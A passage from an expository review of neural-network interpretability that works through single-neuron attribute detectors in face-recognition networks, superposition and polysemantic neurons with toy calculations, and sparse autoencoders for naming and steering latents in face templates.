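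The result for narrow eyes is also odd, because the best neuron scores higher than the best layer. A neuron cannot contain more information than the layer it belongs to, so either the compression to eight numbers lost information or the mix of faces in the test set favoured the neuron.

### Why the middle layers do best

Diniz and Schwartz found that in the middle layers of the network, the classifier did about as well with a layer's eight best neurons as with the whole layer. In the first and last layers, it did much worse with only eight. In the early layers, this is probably because each neuron receives too small a part of the picture to distinguish a spectacle frame from an eyebrow. Replacing the eight neurons with eight whole channels narrowed the gap in the early layers, as this explanation predicts.

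The researchers suggest that neurons in the last layers begin to specialise in identifying people, so information about an attribute spreads over many neurons. For most attributes, a classifier given the whole layer still does well near the end of the network, so the information must still be there, though not in any eight neurons. For pale skin, blur and an open mouth, accuracy falls even with the whole layer, which suggests that the network discards these attributes because they vary between photographs of the same person.

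*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* fits this account, since gender explained on average only 0.45% of the variation in a single unit in the top layer of another network. But the neurons that reached 97% in DeepID2+ were in its last hidden layer, so attributes don't always spread across many units by the end of a network. DeepID2+ had only four convolutional layers, and depth may explain the different results.

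Accuracy also follows a sawtooth pattern from layer to layer. ResNet50 consists of blocks of three convolutional layers. The first two compress the output of the previous block, and the third expands it before the network adds back the original through a shortcut. Accuracy dips inside the blocks and recovers at the shortcuts. Some attribute information therefore seems to bypass the compressed layers, and a search confined to those layers would miss it.

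### Neurons that signal eyeglasses by a low activation

Diniz and Schwartz took the eight best eyeglasses neurons in the 34th layer and, for each, averaged the 100 faces that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least. The glasses did not always appear in the high-activation average, because some of the neurons become less active in response to eyeglasses. This doesn't affect the classifier, which works as long as faces with and without glasses produce different activations. But it could mislead anyone who tries to name such a neuron from the pictures that activate it most, because those pictures would show faces without glasses.

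A network can easily produce such a neuron. Suppose that it has a positive connection to a neuron that responds to faces and a negative connection to one that responds to spectacle frames. It will be active for an ordinary face, and its activation will drop when the person puts on glasses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron $f_j$ encodes the absence of a concept in an image $x$ if adding the concept lowers its activation:

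$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0]),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not.

The averaged faces do not quite establish this for eyeglasses, since they compare different people rather than the same photograph with and without glasses. Glasses also hide part of the face, so a neuron that responds to bare skin between the eyes would become less active simply because less skin is visible.

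Hesse and colleagues did edit photographs, but of ordinary objects and animals rather than faces. For each channel in the final layer of VGG19, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch, but only 0.94 with a patch chosen from those that activated the channel least. Covering part of the picture therefore explains little of the drop. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of 2,048 in a ResNet-50.

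These counts show that inhibition is common, but not that nearly every channel encodes the absence of something a person could name. The researchers searched the whole validation set for the patches that suppressed each channel most, and under their formal definition a concept can be any family of patterns with the same effect. Some cases have an obvious interpretation. For example, a channel that helps the network recognise Border Collies became less active when the picture contained parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed.

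The suppression also affects the network's answers. When Hesse and colleagues pasted eight suppressing patches along the borders of correctly classified photographs, the answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect probably came from the patches adding evidence for some other object. The researchers got a fairer estimate of what absence contributes by letting activations fall but not rise. The answer then changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

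Even when a neuron responds strongly to an attribute, the pictures that activate it most can mislead about what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on every validation photograph. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.52% of its total effect, and the top 15 for 0.258%. Someone who looked only at the top pictures for one channel would have called it a skiing neuron, because it responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals.

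### A search for grandmother cells in hospital data

Faces may be an unusually favourable case, since eyeglasses are large, distinctive and always in the same place. In their paper *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and set it four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes, from broad categories like "transport accidents" down to particular conditions.

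Their method starts from mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a concept applies. Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the share of neurons that are at least as informative about concept $j$ as neuron $i$ is. The two scores are then

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(i,j) = -\log \hat p_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{selectivity}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{surprisal}(i,j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{surprisal}(i,c)}.$$

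The paper measures a neuron's saliency for a concept by its surprisal, which is high if few neurons are as informative about that concept. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one concept, and a perfect grandmother cell would score 1.

The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations in the intensive care task. The best combination of surprisal and selectivity was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. Knauer and Rodner describe the associations as moderate and say they found no true grandmother cells.

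Surprisal has the same weakness as Tao and colleagues' median cut-off, because the top neuron for each concept gets the maximum score of 7.74 even if it is nearly useless. This weakness carries over to selectivity. The scores also imply that, of the 2,304 neurons, the one chosen for congenital malformations was only the fifth most informative about them. It was chosen because it was relatively uninformative about everything else.

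*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) fixed this by using the mutual information itself as the saliency score and shuffling the concept labels to see what chance would produce. In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective. Mental disorders, heart failure and obesity were among the concepts that replaced congenital malformations and transport accidents at the top. The new study left out rare detailed diagnoses and used a different model, so this is not a clean failure to replicate, but the particular neurons in the first study deserve little confidence.

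### Specificity and use

Diniz and Schwartz did not measure selectivity. They report how well the best eyeglasses neuron predicts eyeglasses, but not how well it predicts hats, gender or the other 37 attributes. A neuron that responded only to age or gender could hardly predict glasses with 96% accuracy, but one that responded to any dark line across the bridge of the nose could. Testing each chosen neuron on all 40 attributes would be easy and would rule out some alternative explanations, but only those that CelebA has labels for. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their selectivity score, which covers only the listed concepts and tends to rise as the list gets shorter.

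High accuracy also does not establish that the network uses the neuron to recognise anyone. Diniz and Schwartz infer from it that eyeglasses are relevant to face recognition, but they did not switch the neuron off and see whether recognition changed. In a similar test on language models, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found no task in which altering one neuron changed the model's behaviour, and the smallest effective groups contained hundreds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still supports neurons as the unit of analysis and argues that researchers should exhaust their possibilities before building new units. But it concedes that a reasonably complete account of one behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and it proposes grouping them into clusters.

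## The case for spread-out representation: polysemantic neurons and superposition

Diniz and Schwartz could still predict most attributes from a whole layer near the end of a face network, but no longer from that layer's eight best neurons. These late layers may spread each attribute over hundreds of units, so a search for the best single neuron would miss most of the representation.

Connor Parde and colleagues tested this in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* by deleting units at random from a face template and measuring what information remained.

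### Deleting units from a face template

Their network has 101 layers and learned from 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. Its template has 512 units. The researchers computed templates for about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people, then kept only 256 randomly chosen units, then 128, and so on down to two, with 50 random draws at each size. At each size they tried to recognise the person, classify the person's gender and estimate the viewpoint (how far the head was turned to the side).

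They measured recognition by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | With all 512 units | With fewer units | Units with a significant effect | Variation in one unit explained, on average | Highest for any unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
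| Identity | AUC about 1.0 | 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 | 100% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Gender | 91.1% correct | declines steadily | 71.5% | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| Viewpoint | off by 7.35 degrees | at chance with 32 | 54.7% | 0.20% | 1.8% |

Recognition barely declined until 97% of the template was removed, and it made no difference which units remained. Across all the photographs, 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in absolute value, so this result can't be explained by the units being near copies of each other. They carry different clues to identity, and any small group of them is informative.

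The 69.1% for identity is somewhat inflated. Because there are many people and only about six photographs of each, identity would account for about 16% of the variation even in random numbers. Correcting for this leaves about 63%, which is still far larger than the figures for gender and viewpoint.

The significance counts for gender and viewpoint also need care. With 22,000 photographs, a unit passes the test for gender if gender explains as little as 0.07% of its variation, and the test treats several pictures of one person as independent. But the signals are real, because Parde and colleagues' gender classifier was right for 91.1% of the photographs of people it had not been fitted to.

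A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how such weak units can add up. Suppose that men and women are equally common and that each unit's responses follow a bell curve for each gender. A unit with the average effect of 0.45% would then classify about 53% of faces correctly, and the best unit in the layer about 58%. If all 512 units had the average effect and were independent, the best weighted combination of them would reach about 94%, close to the real figure. A layer can therefore represent gender well even if no single unit does.

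### Directions instead of units

The researchers next looked for the missing structure in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 original axes with 512 perpendicular ones, called components, ordered by how much the templates vary along them. Identity dominated roughly the first 150 components. Gender was concentrated between about 150 and 200, with another peak among the first ten, and viewpoint came after 200.

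Then they measured how closely each unit's axis lined up with each component. The axis of a unit tuned to gender should lie close to the gender components, but none of the 512 axes did. Each unit's similarities were spread evenly over the components, so each unit mixed identity, gender and viewpoint.

Parde and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer the code from the responses of single units, and that meaning lies in directions in activation space. They warn that recording from these units one at a time, as neuroscientists do with brain cells, would be misleading. It would show many units tuned to particular people and none tuned to gender or viewpoint. But each unit helps to separate all the identities, including those for which its activation is low, and the units together carry information about gender and viewpoint that isn't visible in any one of them.

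This is convincing for the layer they studied. Software compares templates by the angle or distance between them, and rotating all the axes together changes neither. The task therefore doesn't favour the network's particular 512 axes, and it would be a strange coincidence if one of them aligned with gender.

The argument is weaker for a network's middle layers, which usually apply a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, to each neuron separately. Rotating the axes before this step would change the result, so the neurons are special directions. This is some reason to expect training to line features up with them. The 96% accuracy that Diniz and Schwartz got from single neurons would be very hard to explain without such alignment. Parde and colleagues themselves expect single-attribute detectors to be more likely at low levels of visual processing.

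### Three features in two neurons

A template with 512 units has room for gender, viewpoint and a few hundred other features to each have their own direction, all at right angles. The superposition hypothesis proposes that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons.

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be 1 if a photograph shows eyeglasses, a hat or a beard, and 0 if it does not. Draw the activations of the two neurons as a point in a plane. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. If each feature pushes the point one unit along its own spoke, and the spoke for eyeglasses lies along the axis of neuron 1, the activations are

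$$n_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(x_2 - x_3).$$

To recover a feature, a later layer can measure how far the point lies along that feature's spoke. For eyeglasses this reading is

$$r_1 = n_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3),$$

and for the hat it is $r_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}n_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}n_2$, which works out to $x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_3)$. Each reading contains the right feature at full strength, minus half of each of the others. That contamination is called interference. The next layer can remove much of it by setting negative readings to zero.

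| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings (glasses, hat, beard) | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Glasses | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hat | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Beard | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Glasses and hat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Glasses and beard | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
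| Hat and beard | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel, and no later layer can distinguish a photograph showing all three from one showing none.

Neuron 1 is the best candidate for an eyeglasses neuron, but it fails the preservation test. Adding a hat to a bare face moves the neuron from 0 to −0.5, and adding a beard as well moves it to −1, even though the face still has no eyeglasses. That total change is as large as the one from adding eyeglasses.

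Adding a threshold that sets negative values to zero helps a lot. The eyeglasses reading is then 0 for all four photographs without glasses, whatever else they show, though it still varies from 1 down to 0 among the photographs with glasses. A detector that reports a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.25 is right about all three features in seven of the eight cases, and fails only when all three are present.

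A threshold on neuron 1 is enough to detect eyeglasses, because their spoke lies along that neuron's axis. Detecting a hat reliably requires a direction that combines neurons. Neuron 2 is the only neuron that rises when a hat appears, but it outputs 0 for a man with a hat and a beard, just as it does for a bare face. The combination $r_2$ gives 0.5 for the man with a hat and a beard, so it detects the hat. If the wheel were turned 30 degrees anticlockwise, eyeglasses would also require a combination, because neuron 1 would output 0 both for a person with glasses and a hat and for a bare face.

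### Why rare features make this cheap

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features collide. Suppose that each of the three is present in a share $p$ of the photographs (its base rate), independently of the others. The alternative to superposition is to give eyeglasses and hats a neuron each, and to drop the beard and always guess its average. Measuring the damage by the squared error of the readings, summed over the features, gives

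$$E_{\text{superposition}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p^2(1+p), \qquad E_{\text{dropping}} = p(1-p).$$

As $p$ falls, the error from superposition shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, because it occurs only when two features are active at once, while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only in proportion to $p$.

| Base rate of each feature | Error with superposition | Error from dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
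| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 6.5% | 0.0068 | 0.061 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Eyeglasses appear in 6.5% of CelebA photographs, and at that frequency superposition does about nine times less damage than the alternative. The two options do equal damage at a frequency of exactly one third. Superposition therefore suits hats and eyeglasses much better than gender, which divides the photographs roughly in half. The calculation assumes that attributes occur independently, and those that tend to occur together would interfere with each other more often.

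Superposition works better in large layers. A 512-unit layer can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in such a layer would typically interfere at about 4% strength, compared with 50% in the two-dimensional toy case. This interference adds up when many features are active at once. With 100 active, the errors from random directions would typically sum to about 40%, nearly as bad as in the toy case. Superposition in a large layer is therefore limited mostly by how many features a typical input contains, and much less by how many exist.

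### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are an observation and superposition is one explanation for them, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but this can also happen when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Take two neurons and only two features, and turn the features' directions by 45 degrees:

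$$n_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons now respond to eyeglasses and hats, so someone who examined them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But adding the two activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ still gives $x_1$ exactly, for every photograph, with no interference. The results of Parde and colleagues look much more like this than like the three-spoked wheel. They found units that mix everything, but they could mostly separate it using no more than 512 directions at right angles.

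A neuron can also look polysemantic because people have no word for its concept. A neuron that measures the contrast between the eyes and the cheeks, for example, would respond to sunglasses, heavy make-up and a low sun, and a researcher labelling it would list three unrelated things. Or a neuron may compute something from several features, such as whether anything covers the face, and so respond to each of them. A network may also represent a feature nonlinearly, in which case any method that looks for directions would fail to find it.

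These explanations call for different remedies. If the features are only rotated, a change of axes recovers them. If they are in superposition, a change of axes can't recover them, and researchers need a larger dictionary of units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to learn. If the neuron represents one unfamiliar concept, researchers should keep the neuron as the unit and improve its description.

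### Giving a neuron several descriptions

Most methods for labelling the neurons of language models give each neuron one description, assuming it represents only one concept. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) allow for several in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They run a large collection of web text through a model and take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations. A clustering program sorts the excerpts into five groups by meaning, and a language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest examples.

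Every neuron gets five descriptions, even if it responds to only one thing. To tell whether it responds to one thing or several, the researchers turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and average the similarity over all pairs. Low similarity indicates a polysemantic neuron, and high similarity a monosemantic one. Earlier work had labeled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods as well as indefinite articles.

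Another step checks a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is again the AUC.

| | One description, earlier methods | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

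The researchers emphasise the right-hand column, but it compares the best of five attempts with a single attempt. With only ten texts per description, the best of five worthless descriptions would score about 0.61 by luck, or more if the ten texts resemble each other. The gains are larger than that, and shuffling the descriptions lowered the scores to near chance, so the best descriptions capture something.

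But a neuron with five meanings should have five good descriptions, and these neurons don't. Apart from the best description, the other four average about 0.60 in GPT-2 XL and 0.47 in Llama, against a chance level of 0.5. For Llama, at least, these scores suggest one moderately good description and four poor ones rather than five concepts. Kopf and colleagues show convincingly that a single label often describes a neuron badly, but it is less clear whether the neuron has many meanings.

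Neuron 3815 raises a further difficulty because "a" and "an" also express a quantity, namely one. Someone who noticed this might describe the neuron as responding to words that express quantity, and so count one concept where the similarity score gives several.

### Neurons that generalise

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* extended this doubt about what counts as unrelated into an attack on the whole superposition view. Cammarata, who wrote the essay, is a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish that view. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early object-recognition network InceptionV1, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

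He calls his general explanation recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron responds to a narrow pattern, and it later comes to respond to related patterns too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think it had combined two unrelated patterns, but following it through training shows how each step led to the next.

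Cammarata also reports an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. If networks mix unrelated things because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix more. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. He saw no size at which unrelated things accumulated in single neurons. He also changed the architecture while keeping the size and the training data fixed, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a change that added no neurons should not have removed it.

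For language models his evidence is more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that goes both above and below zero has two. He acknowledges that the numbers depend on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as a single thing.

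Counting poles also makes neurons look more selective than they are. In the three-spoked wheel, neuron 2 is positive only for hats and negative only for beards. Neuron 1 is positive only for eyeglasses but negative for both hats and beards. Three of the four poles therefore represent a single feature, even though the layer was built as an example of superposition. With many more features per neuron, the poles would soon become mixed, so a figure of 90% is evidence against heavy superposition, but it can't rule out mild superposition.

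Some experts' doubts go beyond the numbers. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The experiment with network sizes seems better than a hunch, but it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of what is "related", and one can find some relation between almost any two things.

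### Predicting neurons from short descriptions

One way to reduce this freedom is to write the description down and test whether someone else can predict the neuron's behaviour from it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons.

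They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron mostly matters when it is strongly active, and a description can focus on those cases. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later parts of the network used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Their examples include a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

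Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its word-by-word simulation of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

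The last two results are more impressive than the first. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely includes a passage about Colorado, and passages about Utah would test the description harder. But writing text that beats 10 billion tokens requires knowing what the neuron responds to, and repairing damage requires getting the strengths roughly right. Tigges and colleagues still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

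How far the first result extends to other models is in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts the text. inneratom-ai have not run that check on the model Goodfire used. These results mean that a complete explanation of a single predicted word would be very long, but they don't show that the neurons are polysemantic, since 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function.

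### What neurons add to the output

PRISM describes what activates a neuron, which may differ from what the neuron then contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, but the neuron promotes the same word in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

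A face network could contain neurons of this kind. For instance, a neuron that responds to both sunglasses and scarves might make later layers rely less on the covered part of the face. This neuron would have a single function, even though it would not count as an eyeglasses neuron.

Shone and Dunlap also report evidence for the spread-out view. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though those neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact. Information can thus be spread over many units that are each readable, unlike in the face template, where single units reveal almost nothing about gender.

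Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same family of model for small groups of neurons that work together. Six neurons, for example, promote words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has little effect because the others compensate. In 10.3% of 10 million new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. Some of the remaining prompts may involve computation spread over thousands of neurons, and others may involve small groups that the search missed, as Shilov and colleagues point out.

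Both camps may be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons that do the computing. Her main reasons are that the stream has far more to carry, and that interference everywhere would make the computation too noisy to work.

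A face template is more like the stream than like those neurons, since it is meant to hold information for later comparison. If face networks have the same division, that would explain why Parde and colleagues found no gender unit in a template while Diniz and Schwartz found an excellent one in a lower layer. Repeating the random deletions in a middle layer would test this, because gender recognition should depend much more on which units remain there than it does in the template, where the choice should hardly matter.

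## The case for building new units: sparse autoencoders and split neurons

If no unit in a face template represents gender or eyeglasses, a researcher who wants one has to build it, and one way is to do so during training. In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) penalised a face network when its filters responded to the same places, and trained it on partly covered faces so that covering one area would change only a few numbers in the template. The filters came to respond to consistent parts such as the eyes, nose and jaw, and recognition was as accurate as before or better. A network can therefore have units that roughly match parts of the face. But this is little evidence about ordinary face networks, and the method separates places on the face, which is easier than separating age from gender.

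Most researchers leave the trained network alone and rewrite its activations in terms of new units, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents, and the decoder tries to recover $x$ from $z$. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*,

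$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

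The first term measures how poorly the autoencoder reconstructs $x$. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term includes eyeglasses or any other attribute as a target.

The penalty on latent activations steers the latents towards features. In the earlier example, two neurons each respond to both eyeglasses and hats because the features lie at 45 degrees to them. A face with glasses and no hat gives each neuron an activation of 0.71. If the latents simply copied the neurons, the penalty would be $1.41\lambda$, whereas a single latent pointing along the eyeglasses direction would reduce it to $\lambda$. As long as the features mostly occur one at a time, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one latent for each feature.

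A dictionary of three latents can have one along each spoke of the three-spoked wheel. A larger dictionary does the same with more directions. In the autoencoders that *SCOUT* trains on face templates, 8,192 directions share a 512-dimensional space, and pairs of directions overlap by only about 5% on average.

The same arithmetic can also produce unwanted latents. In the wheel, a face with both glasses and a hat is a point midway between the two spokes, at distance 1 from the centre. Describing it with the glasses latent and the hat latent incurs a penalty of 2, while a fourth latent pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1. If people in the training photographs often wear glasses and hats together, training therefore favours a "glasses and hat" latent, even if the face network represents them separately.

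The sparsity penalty also shrinks activations. For a feature of strength 1, the activation $a$ that minimises $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is $1 - \lambda/2$ instead of 1. Newer sparse autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

### Naming latents by hand

In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of autoencoder, each with 65,536 latents, on the templates of two face networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. They sampled 200 latents from each autoencoder, and two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each latent most. A latent counted as interpretable if the examiners agreed on what the photographs had in common. The paper presents 16 such latents, including ones for infants, baseball caps, covered mouths and eyeglasses.

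They then edited photographs to remove the attribute. Across 16 photographs for eyeglasses, the latent's average activation fell from 0.17 to 0.002. For baseball caps it fell from 1.52 to zero. This is a better test of sensitivity than Diniz and Schwartz's averaged faces, because it compares each person with and without glasses.

The evidence for specificity is weaker. Rot and colleagues conclude that removing the glasses switched off only the latent in question, because the number of active latents hardly changed (from 302 to 300). But a count doesn't show which latents are active or how strongly. The lengths and similarity they report imply that the template moved by about half its own length. The eyeglasses latent is weak compared with the average active latent in that autoencoder (about 0.8), so it can hardly account for such a large change by itself, and other latents probably changed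 too.

In a survey of 89 people, nearly everyone described the infant and caricature latents as the examiners had, but only 25% did so for "squinting" and 17% for "large forehead". So two examiners can agree on a pattern that most people don't see. The published results do not cover eyeglasses.

### Searching for a latent by description

Inspecting thousands of latents by hand is impractical, and *SCOUT*, from an overlapping group of researchers, automates the search. Its autoencoders rewrite the 512 numbers of a template as 8,192 latents, of which 32 are active on average. A user describes a concept in words, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, ranks the training photographs. The program takes the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest, and calculates for each latent $n$ and concept $c$

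$$S_n(c) = r_n^+(c) - r_n^-(c),$$

where $r_n^+$ and $r_n^-$ are the shares of the two groups in which the latent is active. A latent that was active for 900 of the clearest eyeglasses photographs and 20 of the others would score $0.88 - 0.02 = 0.86$.

The ten highest-scoring latents go through a second check. For each one, the program collects the 10,000 photographs that activate it most, with at most one per person, and rejects the latent unless CLIP classifies at least 80% of the photographs as showing the concept.

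Both checks are needed. For example, Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" latent in the image model DINOv2 and found one that was active on Brazilian scenes. But in a standard photograph collection, the images that activated it most were of lamps.

To test a latent further, the researchers push a template along the latent's direction and restore its length to 1:

$$x'(\alpha) = \frac{x + \alpha\,\tilde{d}_n}{\lVert x + \alpha\,\tilde{d}_n \rVert}.$$

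Here $\tilde{d}_n$ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A separate network generates a face from the edited template, and CLIP scores that face with prompts not used in the search. The gain is the increase in this score. The table compares the results with two methods that edit the picture and then compute a new template from it. Each cell gives the highest gain and the similarity between the edited and original templates at that gain.

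| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.93 at 0.90 | 0.93 at 0.71 | 0.96 at 0.66 |
| Bald | 0.92 at 0.91 | 0.96 at 0.49 | 0.88 at 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84 at 0.86 | 0.92 at 0.63 | 0.96 at 0.47 |
| East Asian | 0.53 at 0.76 | 0.71 at 0.12 | 0.69 at 0.46 |

The eyeglasses result looks excellent, since it achieves the same gain with a much smaller loss of similarity. However, each curve continues until fewer than 10% of the cases reach the gain, so these gains are not averages, and 0.93 may describe only the most responsive tenth of cases.

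The similarities are not quite comparable either. If a latent's direction is at right angles to the template, the similarity after the push is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, whatever the latent represents. A similarity of 0.90 then means only that the push was about 0.48. The other two methods send an edited picture back through the face network, so their similarities also reflect every side effect of the edit. Sending SCOUT's drawings back through the network would be a fairer comparison. Such a small push still makes the decoder draw glasses, which is notable, and a control with random directions of the same length would show how unusual that is.

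Pushing along a latent's direction has only a small effect on identity matching. *SCOUT* set a threshold at which 1% of pairs of different people would wrongly match. At that threshold, the four face networks failed to match 0.20% to 0.33% of pairs of the same person. After a push of strength 1 along each latent's direction in turn, the failure rate averaged 0.41% to 0.43% and reached 0.73% for the worst direction. The small effect is useful for anyone who wants to edit templates, but it reveals little about the latents, because a push of that size at right angles to everything else only multiplies similarities by about 0.71, which would leave most pairs of the same person above the threshold.

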